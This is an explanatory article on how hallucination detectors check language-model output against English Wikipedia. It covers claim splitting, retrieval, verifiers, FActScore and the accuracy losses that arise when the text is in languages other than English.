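# Detecting hallucinations by checking text against Wikipedia, and why accuracy falls across languages

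## Hallucinations, reference texts and measures of detection

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text that sometimes contains errors, which researchers call hallucinations. Because a wrong sentence usually looks just like a right one, researchers have built detectors that mark the parts of a generated text that are probably false. A common design searches a reference corpus, a fixed collection of texts that the designers trust, and flags anything it cannot find support for there. The corpus is most often English Wikipedia.

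Checking Korean or Swahili text against English Wikipedia requires a detector to work across languages, which adds sources of error. The search can miss an article that has the answer, and translation can alter the claim before it is checked. English Wikipedia may also have nothing on a local politician whom Korean newspapers cover every day. Even with the right English passage, the detector can misjudge what it implies about a Korean sentence. How much accuracy the detector loses depends on which of these failures occur and whether a later step makes up for them.

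### False, contradicted and not found

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning as it moved between fields. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Chatbots often answer questions without a source document, and for them the word came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. People who use a detector normally want to find hallucinations in this last sense.

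A detector has access only to its reference, though, and the reference doesn't contain every fact. Suppose the encyclopedia article on an invented lighthouse, Skarn Light, gives only two facts: it opened in 1871 and is 31 metres tall. A language model writes, "Skarn Light opened in 1817. Its first keeper was Anna Reid, and its lamp burned whale oil." A claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information, so this text makes three. The article contradicts the claim about the opening date. It doesn't mention the keeper or the lamp, so those two claims are not found. Now suppose the island's archive shows that Anna Reid was the first keeper and that the lamp burned paraffin. Then the date claim is contradicted and false, the whale oil claim is not found and false, and the keeper claim is not found but true.

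Software that flags every unsupported claim will catch the hallucinations about the date and the whale oil, but it will also raise a false alarm over the claim about Anna Reid. Flagging only contradictions avoids the false alarm but misses the whale oil hallucination. No rule that relies on the article alone can classify all three claims correctly.

The more complete a page is, the more a missing fact should count against a claim. A film's absence from an actor's full filmography is decent evidence that the actor wasn't in it, but a two-line article on a lighthouse is no evidence about its keepers. The reference can also be wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by English Wikipedia. Seven were contradicted only by the page as a whole, often because it lacked a fact it should have contained if the claim were true,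 and one was marked unsupported because of an error in Wikipedia itself.

Even the difference between "contradicted" and "not found" has to be defined. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 short claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The guidelines advised annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NotEnoughInfo, even though Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. With guidelines like these, the annotators reached an agreement of 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

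Later work often dropped the distinction. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of datasets for testing whether one text is consistent with another, reuses the FEVER claims but merges Refuted and NotEnoughInfo into a single "inconsistent" class. This is reasonable for summaries, which are judged against their source document. In factual checking, however, a true claim can be flagged as inconsistent because the reference doesn't cover it. The less an encyclopedia covers, the more of these false alarms are possible.

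### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detector flags hallucinations. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of all hallucinations that it flags. For Skarn Light, flagging everything unsupported gives three flags, two of them right, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/2. Flagging only contradictions gives one flag, which is right, so precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2.

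Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the same trade on real answers. Human annotators labelled 900 answers, which three small language models had given to English questions, as factually correct or hallucinated. Other language models then labelled the same answers with the help of a short reference answer. Among the 300 answers from one of the small models, Llama-3-8B, the human labels counted 134 as hallucinated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, under a prompt that made support by the reference the test, flagged 201. Of these, 131 were right and 70 were false alarms, and it missed 3 hallucinations:

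- precision = 131 / 201 = 65%
- recall = 131 / 134 = 98%

A different prompt separated absence from contradiction and allowed correct additions. With it, the same model flagged 128 answers, 113 of them rightly, and missed 21:

- precision = 113 / 128 = 88%
- recall = 113 / 134 = 84%

Changing the definition of an error, without changing the model, moved precision by 23 percentage points. Using a more capable model does not solve the problem either. Under the support-based prompt, the larger GPT-5.4 raised 110 false alarms on these answers, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 raised 27. An older program, trained only to decide whether one text follows from another, flagged 288 of the 300 answers. A reference answer of a few words contains far less information than an encyclopedia article, so these counts are probably near the worst that a Wikipedia-based detector would produce, but such a detector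 should still err in the same direction.

Precision and recall can also be used to correct a raw count. The number of flags, times precision, divided by recall, gives the number of hallucinations: 201 × 0.652 / 0.978 = 134. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used this correction in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* to estimate how often models hallucinate in 30 languages. Each estimate can only be as accurate as the precision and recall figures for that language.

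### Why the reference is usually English Wikipedia

Some detectors use no reference text. They sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning sign. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. But a model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it every time, and in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that this measure did about as well as chance on such errors. Outside evidence does not share the model's mistake, so Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, consider it most useful where the model's own knowledge is unreliable.

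English Wikipedia became the standard source of that evidence partly because of its size and open licence. Anyone may copy, divide and redistribute the text, so different teams can work from an identical snapshot. However, in *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) complained that each dataset used its own version of Wikipedia, which forced researchers to index millions of documents again for every new task. They moved eleven datasets onto one English snapshot from August 2019, with 5.9 million articles, and released search systems to go with it.

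Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, checked biographies in nine languages against the English Wikipedia. They argued that scores based on different editions would be hard to compare because Wikipedias differ in size and scope. Another reason to use English was that parts of the checking software they had adopted existed only for that language.

The differences in size are large, as the counts for December 2026 show:

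| Wikipedia edition | Articles | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 |
| German | 3,170,005 | 33,262 |
| Spanish | 2,154,378 | 36,152 |
| Arabic | 1,341,731 | 5,443 |
| Hindi | 172,538 | 818 |
| Amharic | 15,753 | 71 |

The English Wikipedia has more than twice as many articles as the German edition and about 460 times as many as the Amharic. But an edition can be less useful than its article count suggests. The Waray Wikipedia, in a language with some 3.6 million speakers in the Philippines, has about 1.27 million articles and only around 80 active users, because bots generated most of the text. Many bot-made articles in the Dutch edition are only a few lines long, so a detector has little to check a claim against.

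### Keyword search and embeddings

A retriever is the component that searches the corpus and ranks passages for each claim. The older kind uses keyword search, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. A rare word such as "Skarn" counts for much more than a common one such as "opened". The usual formula, BM25, also limits the credit for repeating a word and adjusts for the length of the passage. Keyword search is fast and good with names, but it cannot match words by meaning. A French query about the "phare de Skarn" shares only the name with the English article. In *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of search across languages, BM25 placed 99% of the relevant passages in the query's own language among its top 20 results on one dataset. When versions of the same passages in other languages also counted as relevant, the figure was 14%.

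The other approach uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The retriever computes an embedding for every passage in advance and one for each query, then ranks the passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the query's. The standard measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), where a·b multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a when drawn as an arrow. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A multilingual embedding is meant to place the French "phare" close to "lighthouse", so that a query can match a passage with which it shares no words. Embeddings can blur details that keyword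 search keeps, such as an unusual surname, so many systems use both. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, did this over English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million overlapping pieces.

### Scoring the search and the spans

Recall at k is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If the corpus holds two passages relevant to a claim and the retriever ranks them first and fourth, recall at 1 is 1/2 and recall at 5 is 2/2. A more lenient variant measures only whether at least one relevant passage appears among the first k. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition in matching social media posts to existing fact-checks, used this variant to score entrants' top ten results. One relevant passage is often enough for a detector, but about 17% of the claims in FEVER required a combination of several sentences.

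Unlike either version, mean average precision at 5 (MAP@5) takes account of the order of the first k results. For a single query, each relevant passage in the first five results contributes the share of results up to and including that rank that are relevant. The query's score is the sum of those shares divided by the number of relevant passages (or by five, if there are more than five). Claim A has relevant passages at ranks 1 and 4, so its score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. If claim B has one relevant passage, at rank 2, its score is 1/2 = 0.5. MAP@5 is the mean score over all queries, here 0.625.

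Kobus and colleagues report a MAP@5 of 0.81 for English questions, but readers cannot tell from that score alone how often the retriever missed the right page. A retriever that always ranks the one right page second scores 0.5, as does one that ranks it first for half the queries and misses it entirely for the rest. The difference can affect the verifier, the component that decides whether the evidence supports a claim. If the verifier receives all five results, it may work just as well when the right page is second, but a missing page leaves it without evidence.

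Some detectors mark a span, the exact stretch of characters that is wrong, instead of a whole claim. The measure for these is intersection over union, or IoU. With P for the set of characters the detector marked and G for the set that human annotators marked,

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|,

that is, the characters in both sets divided by the characters in either. In "Skarn Light opened in 1817." the wrong part is "1817", four characters. A detector that marks "in 1817" has marked seven characters, including the right four, and scores 4/7 = 0.57. Marking the whole sentence, 27 characters, scores 4/27 = 0.15.

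Marking all of the text as hallucinated can score well or badly depending on the language. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) lists the results of this strategy on the test data of Mu-SHROOM, a competition in finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages. The IoU was 0.19 in Spanish, 0.35 in English and 0.54 in Swedish, because hallucinations took up more of the text in some languages than in others. A detector with an IoU of 0.45 would therefore do better than this strategy in English but worse in Swedish.

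## How a detector checks text against Wikipedia

Most detectors that consult a reference corpus go through the same five stages. Take the earlier answer about the lighthouse, which began "Skarn Light opened in 1817", where the encyclopedia article gives 1871. For the claim about the date, the stages run as follows:

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The whole answer | The claim "Skarn Light opened in 1817" |
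| Forming a query | The claim | The search text "Skarn Light opened 1817" |
| Retrieval and reranking | The search text and the corpus | A few passages, best first, one of which gives 1871 |
| Verdict | The claim and the passages | "Contradicted" |
| Mapping | The verdict and the whole answer | Characters 23 to 26, "1817" |

The claims about the keeper and the lamp reach the verdict stage without a passage that mentions either.

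### Splitting the answer

A sentence is too large a unit to check because it can mix supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues had people examine biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. The average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed the two kinds. Their software therefore splits an answer into sentences and gives each one to InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, with several worked examples and an instruction to break the sentence into independent facts.

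Each claim has to make sense alone. "Its first keeper was Anna Reid" must become "The first keeper of Skarn Light was Anna Reid" so that the claim identifies the building. How finely to split the text is a matter of judgement. Human experts who revised InstructGPT's lists split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. In the annotated data, one sentence listing the performer Ylona Garcia's television appearances becomes eight claims. One of them is "ASAP is a TV show", which counts as much towards the final score as any claim about Garcia.

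Lists and headings cause cruder errors. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) applied the same software to a customer service answer with numbered steps. The sentence splitter separated the numbers from their steps, and the resulting claims included "The PIN number is 5", which was not in the answer. The claims made sense when the researchers gave the model the whole answer without splitting it into sentences.

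### Finding the evidence

The simplest query is the claim itself, to which Min and colleagues add the name of the person the biography is about. A detector can also search with the user's original question, on the theory that a page that answers the question can be used to check someone else's answer. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried both on the English test data of Mu-SHROOM, the competition in marking hallucinated spans. Their detector, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had an IoU of 0.44 with no retrieved text, 0.56 when it searched with the question, and 0.55 when it searched with the claims. Having evidence mattered much more than the choice of query. The choice probably matters more for long answers, since a search for "When did Skarn Light open?" is unlikely to return a passage about lamp fuel.

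Some systems reduce the query to keywords. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, got their best results when GPT-3.5 chose the keywords and the detector read full web pages from a Google search. A version that used hand-written keyword rules and read only the first 200 characters of Wikipedia articles did worse. The comparison can't separate the effect of the keywords from that of the amount of text, but 200 characters is barely enough for a person's dates and profession.

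The retriever then returns its best passages. Min and colleagues cut each article into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and take the top five, but they search only the article about the person. This means the retriever doesn't have to find the right article among millions, which is the hardest part of retrieval. It also means the choice of retriever makes almost no difference. They scored the final verdicts by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). On InstructGPT's biographies, F1 was 78.5% with keyword search and 79.2% with the best embedding model.

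This restriction excludes evidence elsewhere in the encyclopedia. For example, a table in the England team's Wikipedia article listed the cricketer Jack Leach as a left-handed batter, and one of the human annotators missed it. Kobus and colleagues' ATLANTIS system, by contrast, searched the whole English edition.

Many detectors add a reranker, a second model that processes the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. This catches details that separately computed embeddings can miss. Reranking is too slow for millions of passages, so the reranker scores only the retriever's shortlist and cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

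Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, measured what better evidence was worth to FAVA, a detector that also corrects the errors it finds. They ran it on biographies by Alpaca 13B, a small open model, and estimated the share of supported claims before and after:

| Evidence given to FAVA | Supported claims after editing |
|---|---|
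| No editing | 42.5% |
| Top passage | 44.2% |
| Top five passages | 47.0% |
| Top five, reranked | 47.7% |
| Top four, plus the opening paragraph of the person's own article | 50.1% |

Making sure that the right article was there helped more than putting the passages in a better order.

### Verdict and span

Min and colleagues give the verifier a prompt containing the five passages, then the claim, then the question "True or False?". If the model's probabilities are available, the software compares those for "True" and "False". Otherwise it searches the reply for either word. If the reply contains neither, the code that Min (2023) released counts it as support unless it includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information". A reply such as "The passages are silent here" would therefore count as support for a claim that had no evidence.

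However, missing evidence caused most of the wrong verdicts that Min and colleagues examined. In 21 of 30 errors that ChatGPT made as a verifier, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five more, ChatGPT reached the right verdict when it saw only the relevant passage, but not when it saw other passages as well. Two claims made no sense outside their original context, and one error was the annotator's. In the one remaining case, ChatGPT had the right passage and misjudged the claim without any of these problems. The sample is small and the model dates from 2023, but a stronger verifier could not have found evidence that was missing from its input.

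Mapping the verdict back to the text can undo good work at the previous stage. Huang and colleagues compared three designs on English answers, with the question as the query:

- The model copies out the unsupported words, and the software looks for the identical string in the answer. IoU was 0.56.
- A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, and the software marks the words that o1 deleted or replaced. IoU was 0.53.
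- The model checks separate facts against a network of entities and relations built from the evidence, and a further prompt asks which words expressed each false fact. IoU was 0.22.

On inspection, the last design identified false facts reasonably well, but the further prompt often marked them in the wrong place in the answer. String matching also fails if the model changes a letter while copying, and it is ambiguous if the same date occurs twice in the answer.

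People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Members of Huang's team marked the English validation answers themselves and reached an average IoU of 0.43 against the official labels, while their best system reached 0.57. They suspected that they had lacked the exact reference texts and had followed slightly different rules. A detector can therefore find the right error and still get a low IoU because its boundaries differ from the official ones.

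### FActScore

Many applications need a single number for a whole answer, or for a whole model, and FActScore is the most widely used. Let y be an answer, A the list of its claims and C the reference. The score of the answer is the share of its claims that the reference supports:

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

where |A| is the number of claims. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answered, and refusals do not count. The Skarn Light answer scores 0/3, because claims that the article never mentions count as unsupported too.

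The definition assumes that whether the reference supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Even in a biography, two annotators could disagree about whether Wikipedia supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". The title of his Wikipedia article includes "inventor", but his best-known device, the metal detector, already existed when he patented it.

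Because the score is a kind of precision, a model can raise it by writing less. An answer with one safe claim gets 100%. The released code therefore includes a length penalty, which is absent from the paper's definition. With n claims and a threshold γ, set to 10 by default, the code multiplies the score by

exp(1 − γ/n) if n ≤ γ, and by 1 if n > γ.

An answer with ten claims gets no penalty, since exp(0) = 1. If every claim is supported, an answer with five claims scores exp(−1) = 37%, and one with three scores 10%. Users can switch the penalty off, so two published FActScores may not be comparable. *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) prints the formula as exp((1 − γ)/n), which would reduce the score of a fully supported ten-claim answer to 41%.

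Brevity can still inflate a model's score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared methods of training models to be more accurate. After training with one method, FAITH, a model made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, of which 0.4 were supported. With another, KnowRL, it made 29.8, of which 11.3 were supported. By ratio alone the first model looks much better, though its biographies contain almost no information. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead scores completeness, using a checklist of what an answer should contain. A missing item scores 0 and a contradicted one scores below 0, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

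A FActScore also depends on which model verifies the claims. Min and colleagues paid people about $4 per biography to check biographies written by three systems, then used software to estimate the same scores. Lage and Ostermann (2025) repeated the test with open models in *OpenFActScore*. The table gives the share of claims judged supported.

| Verifier | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's | PerplexityAI's |
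|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Gemma with passages | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen with passages | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo with passages | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Every verifier given passages ranked the three systems correctly, but their estimates for InstructGPT ranged from 43% to 67%. FActScore is therefore better for ranking models with a single verifier than for measuring how often a model is wrong. The scores contain some error even when every claim comes from the reference. When Chataigner and colleagues used the small Mistral-7B to check English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, most scores fell between 90% and 100%.

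A detector can estimate the average accurately and still misjudge individual claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, a small Llama model with an additional statistical check estimated that 58.7% of claims were supported, almost exactly the human figure, while ChatGPT, used as a detector, estimated 65.1%. But ChatGPT did better on individual claims, with an F1 of 80% against 71%. The Llama system's average was close because its false alarms and misses happened to cancel out, whereas ChatGPT's errors were mostly unsupported claims that it accepted.

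### Kinds of verifier

The oldest way to compare a claim with a passage is to count shared words, as ROUGE does when scoring summaries. Suppose the passage reads "Skarn Light opened in 1871". The false claim "Skarn Light opened in 1817" has four of its five words in common with the passage, or 80%. The true claim "The lighthouse at Skarn began service in 1871" has only three of eight, or 38%. A threshold set between these two scores would accept the false claim and flag the true one.

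Natural language inference, or NLI, addresses this problem. An NLI model learns from labelled pairs of texts to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". NLI models are small, need little computing power and tolerate paraphrase, but they do worse on text unlike their training data. Chataigner and colleagues cite earlier work in which NLI models transferred poorly to summaries and had trouble locating the error within a text. The older program that flagged nearly every answer in Valjakka and colleagues' comparison used NLI.

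A prompted language model needs no special training and can combine several passages, but its verdicts are sensitive to the prompt. Min and colleagues tried having the model turn each claim into a question and compare the claim's answer with the one it found in the passages. For "Samuel Oboh is an architect", the question was what Oboh's job was. The model found "Vice President" in the passages and rejected the claim, which was true. With this method, a small Llama model's F1 on InstructGPT's biographies was 65%, compared with 79% when the prompt asked "True or False?".

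The model's prior associations can also override the passages. The Llama verifier accepted the claim that Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of the name, even though it had retrieved text to consult. The additional statistical check rejected the claim. That check hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how probable the word is given passages from the corpus. One of those passages described Oboh as a Canadian architect. Combining the verifier with this check helped the Llama models but not ChatGPT, which may already have been less prone to such mistakes.

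A token classifier labels each word or piece of a word as hallucinated or not, rather than judging whole claims, so it needs no mapping stage. The organisers of Mu-SHROOM trained one as a baseline from XLM-R, a multilingual language model. Hong and colleagues found that this baseline and marking nothing at all did worst in every language. A token classifier can learn which kinds of words tend to be wrong, such as dates and names, but it needs evidence to determine whether a particular date is wrong.

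FAVA combines evidence with training. Mishra and colleagues took some 30,000 Wikipedia passages and 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, and had ChatGPT rewrite the passages as blog posts, tweets and other genres. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then planted errors of six types:

- a wrong name, number or other entity
- a wrong relation, such as "acquired" for "was acquired by"
- a sentence that contradicts the evidence as a whole
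- an invented thing
- an opinion
- a statement that no available evidence confirms or refutes

A small Llama 2 model learned to read the corrupted text with the original passage and four others, then reproduce the text with errors tagged and, where possible, corrected. In use, it receives the answer and the top five Wikipedia passages, so it does the splitting, judging and mapping in a single step.

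On ChatGPT's answers, FAVA scored an F1 of 80% at telling sentences with errors from those without. FActScore scored 68%, ChatGPT with passages 65%, and GPT-4 61%, though the researchers gave GPT-4 no passages because of the cost. FAVA's lead is probably due in part to its training on the same six error types that the human annotators used to label the test answers. It was still weak on invented things and unverifiable statements. Five passages are seldom enough for these, since a detector has to search widely and find nothing to show that something does not exist.

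Models trained to detect hallucinations kept their advantage after 2023. In *FRED* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's small Phi-4 found more of the errors in FAVA's data than OpenAI's much larger o3 did. But a language model had inserted those errors on request, so they may follow patterns that spontaneous hallucinations do not.

### HalluSearch and the written reference

*HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Abdallah and El-Beltagy, 2025) describes a complete detector for the 14 languages of Mu-SHROOM. OpenAI's GPT-4o first splits the answer into claims, including short ones such as "Yes", and records the exact words behind each. The system then submits the user's question to Google Search and takes the highest-ranked result from a reputable source, preferring Wikipedia. Given this text and the list of claims, GPT-4o copies out any words that conflict with the text. String matching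 locates those words in the answer, and the system assigns their characters a hallucination probability of 1 and all others 0.

If the search returns nothing, the system extracts keywords and searches again. If that also fails, GPT-4o writes a short passage on the question in the same language, and the system uses this passage in place of the reference.

Abdallah and El-Beltagy reproduce the record of one such case. A French question asked for the original name of the town of Kaspiysk, with "ville" misspelt as "vile". A Google search for the question returned nothing. The extracted keywords, "vile Kaspiisk création", kept the misspelling, and a search for them also returned nothing. GPT-4o then answered the question from memory.

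Checking an answer against this passage is circular, because GPT-4o both wrote the passage and compares the answer with it. If GPT-4o has the wrong name for the town, the detector will flag a correct answer. If the model under test learned the same wrong name, perhaps from the same websites, its hallucination will match the passage and the detector will miss it. The verdict carries no more information than asking GPT-4o whether the answer is right, although it appears to be based on a source.

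The fallback also tends to be used on obscure topics, where search often fails and models make the most mistakes. In tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in its likely training data to 16% for those mentioned least. Abdallah and El-Beltagy acknowledge that the written passage may itself contain hallucinations, but they kept it so that the verifier would always have some text to work with. They report that the system had to rely on it for Basque and Farsi, which have fewer pages online.

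### When no evidence turns up

A search can return nothing, or it can return passages that are irrelevant to the claim. Irrelevant passages are more common with an encyclopedia, because there is nearly always some nearest match. The detector needs a rule for both cases. It can flag the claim, rely on the model's memory, or abstain by reporting that it could not check.

FActScore's definition amounts to the first rule. To see what the rule does on its own, assume a perfect verifier that never misreads a passage. Of 100 claims, 90 are true and 10 are false. If the retriever finds evidence for 90% of the true claims, the verifier clears 81 of them and the detector flags the other 9. All 10 false claims get flagged too, since no passage supports them. That makes 19 flags, 10 of them right:

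- precision = 10 / 19 = 53%
- recall = 10 / 10 = 100%

If the retriever finds evidence for only 60% of the true claims, 36 true claims have none and the detector raises 46 flags:

- precision = 10 / 46 = 22%
- recall = 10 / 10 = 100%

The text and the verifier have not changed. To reach a precision of 90%, the retriever would have to find evidence for almost 99% of the true claims. Precision also depends heavily on how many claims are false. If 50 out of 100 were false, finding evidence for 90% of the true ones would give a precision of 50 / 55 = 91%. As language models become more accurate, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will therefore be false.

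Flagging claims that Wikipedia doesn't support may have looked harmless in 2023 because few of those claims turned out to have support elsewhere. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, and found support for only 3. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Wikipedia did not mention. Missing evidence is a good sign of a hallucination when a model invents most of what it writes about obscure people, but a much weaker sign when the model is usually right.

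When the passages do not settle a claim, a detector can rely on the verifier model's memory to judge it. Suppose again that the retriever finds evidence for 60% of the 90 true claims, and that it also finds a contradicting passage for 6 of the 10 false ones. That leaves 36 true and 4 false claims to judge from memory. If the model accepts 30 of the true ones and rejects 2 of the false ones, the detector flags 14 claims: the 6 contradicted by a passage, plus the 6 true and 2 false claims that the model rejects from memory. Eight of these flags are correct, so precision rises from 22% to 57%, but the detector misses 2 hallucinations and recall falls to 80%.

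Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which facts the model has learned. Without passages, ChatGPT accepted 82% of InstructGPT's claims, although human annotators found only 42.5% supported. It flagged about 18% of the claims, while 57.5% were unsupported, so even if every flag was correct, it caught less than a third of the unsupported claims. Current models have learned more facts than the ChatGPT of 2023, but they too will be least reliable on the obscure claims for which the search finds nothing.

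A detector that abstains flags only the 6 claims that a passage contradicts and sets 40 aside as unchecked:

| Rule when evidence is missing | Flags | Right | Precision | Recall | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the claim | 46 | 10 | 22% | 100% | 0 |
| Rely on memory | 14 | 8 | 57% | 80% | 0 |
| Abstain | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 40 |

The precision of 100% is correct but makes the detector look somewhat better than it is, because 4 of the 10 hallucinations are among the claims it left unchecked. Competitions such as Mu-SHROOM don't allow "unchecked" as an answer, since a system must either mark a character or leave it unmarked. Outside a competition, a detector can check the remaining claims against another source. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) checks every claim against Wikipedia first and submits only the unsupported ones to Google Search. Web pages,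 unlike a passage that GPT-4o generates for the check, may contain facts that the verifier doesn't already have. Checking Wikipedia first also saves money, because a long answer can contain hundreds of claims, and settling each one by web search requires a rewrite, a query and a judgement.

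## Finding English evidence for text in another language

A claim in French shares few words with the English passage that could confirm or refute it. Suppose the chatbot repeats in French its mistake about the lighthouse: "Le phare de Skarn a ouvert en 1817." The English article gives 1871, and a detector can reach it in three ways. It can translate the claim into English and search with the translation. It can use multilingual embeddings to compare the French claim directly with English passages. Or it can look up the lighthouse in the French Wikipedia and follow the link to the English article.

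### Translating the query

Once the claim is in English, the detector can use any English search engine, embedding model or reranker. Translation also takes little compute, because only a sentence or so needs translating rather than millions of passages.

Short texts are hard to translate, though. "Phare" can mean a lighthouse or a car's headlight, and an eight-word claim offers little context for choosing between them. A query about "the Skarn headlight" would probably still succeed, since it contains the rare word "Skarn". A wrong name does more damage because keyword search needs the spelling that the English article uses, and many Arabic and Korean names have several spellings in Latin letters. Film and book titles are also difficult, because the English title may be nothing like a literal translation. If the verifier also receives the translated claim, a mistake can distort the verdict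 as well as the search.

Kobus and colleagues, a team at Airbus, used this method in ATLANTIS. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from November 2023 and cut it into 21 million pieces of 312 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. A Spanish question then goes through four steps:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, translates the question into English.
2. BM25 and an English embedding model both score the pieces. The system puts the two sets of scores on a common scale, combines them and keeps the best 25 pieces.
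3. A reranker gives each of the 25 pieces a new score.
4. A clustering algorithm groups the pieces by their reranker scores, and the system keeps the most relevant ones. It keeps between 1 and 23 pieces per question, with a median of 4 for French and 6 for Spanish.

On the test questions of Mu-SHROOM, MAP@5 was 0.81 for English, 0.70 for Spanish, 0.63 for German and 0.62 for French. The scoring method makes it hard to tell whether translation caused the drop. The system returned English articles, but the correct answer for a German question was an article in the German Wikipedia. Kobus and colleagues therefore used Wikipedia's links between editions to convert the address of each English result into that of its German counterpart, and checked whether this was the right page.

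The score therefore falls if Mistral mistranslates the question, if the search misses the right article, or if the right German article has no English counterpart, which makes a hit impossible. Kobus and colleagues blame both translation and missing counterparts, but did not measure how much each contributed.

Either missing English articles or errors in translation and search could account for the whole drop. Suppose that each question has one right article, that 22% of the German ones lack an English counterpart, and that the search works as well on the rest as it does in English. The score would be 0.81 × 0.78 = 0.63, the actual German figure, even with no translation errors. If every article had a counterpart, translation and search would have to explain the whole drop. The remedy would be a larger reference in the first case and a better translator in the second.

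Converting addresses can also lead to wrong scores for individual results. An English article on the surrounding region might contain the answer but count as a miss because its German counterpart is not the right page. The English counterpart of the right page counts as a hit even if it leaves out the fact in question.

### Multilingual embeddings

With multilingual embeddings, a detector can search with a French claim without translating it. *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) used this method to check claims in 25 languages against web pages. It put a short English instruction describing the task before each claim, retrieved the 20 closest passages, then ranked them again to choose five for a language model to judge. Both rankings used the same embedding model, so the second probably changed little. A separate reranker could have corrected more mistakes.

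Multilingual models vary widely in how well they match texts across languages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) tested five of them on Wikipedia articles in eight languages, always with a query in a different language from the article. XLM-R, which was trained on text in 100 languages but not for retrieval, placed the right article among its first 100 results for 1.0% of queries. Two models trained for retrieval, Multilingual-E5 and Nomic, did so for 48.3% and 82.6% of queries. Training XLM-R on pairs of queries and relevant articles raised its score to 21.2%. On another dataset, where all the queries were in English, the same kind of training raised its score from 4.3% to 96.0%.

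Few such pairs exist for languages with little digital text. Annan, Aziz and Moore (2026), in *MargEmbed-Akan*, got round this for Twi, one of the most widely spoken languages in Ghana, by machine-translating 35,495 English questions. Each question came with its answer passage and seven passages that looked similar but were wrong. An existing model, the teacher, computed the cosine similarity between the English question and each of the eight passages, which gave the numbers t₁ to t₈. A copy of that model, the student, did the same with the Twi question, which gave s₁ to s₈. Training then adjusted the student to reduce

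KL(softmax(t / 0.05) ‖ softmax(s / 0.05)).

Softmax turns the eight similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's shares are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies small differences. If one passage is 0.05 more similar than another, its share is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as large. The student therefore learns to rank English passages for a Twi question as the teacher ranks them for the English original. The researchers also trained the student on the English questions to keep it from getting worse at English. The training took 34 minutes on one graphics processor.

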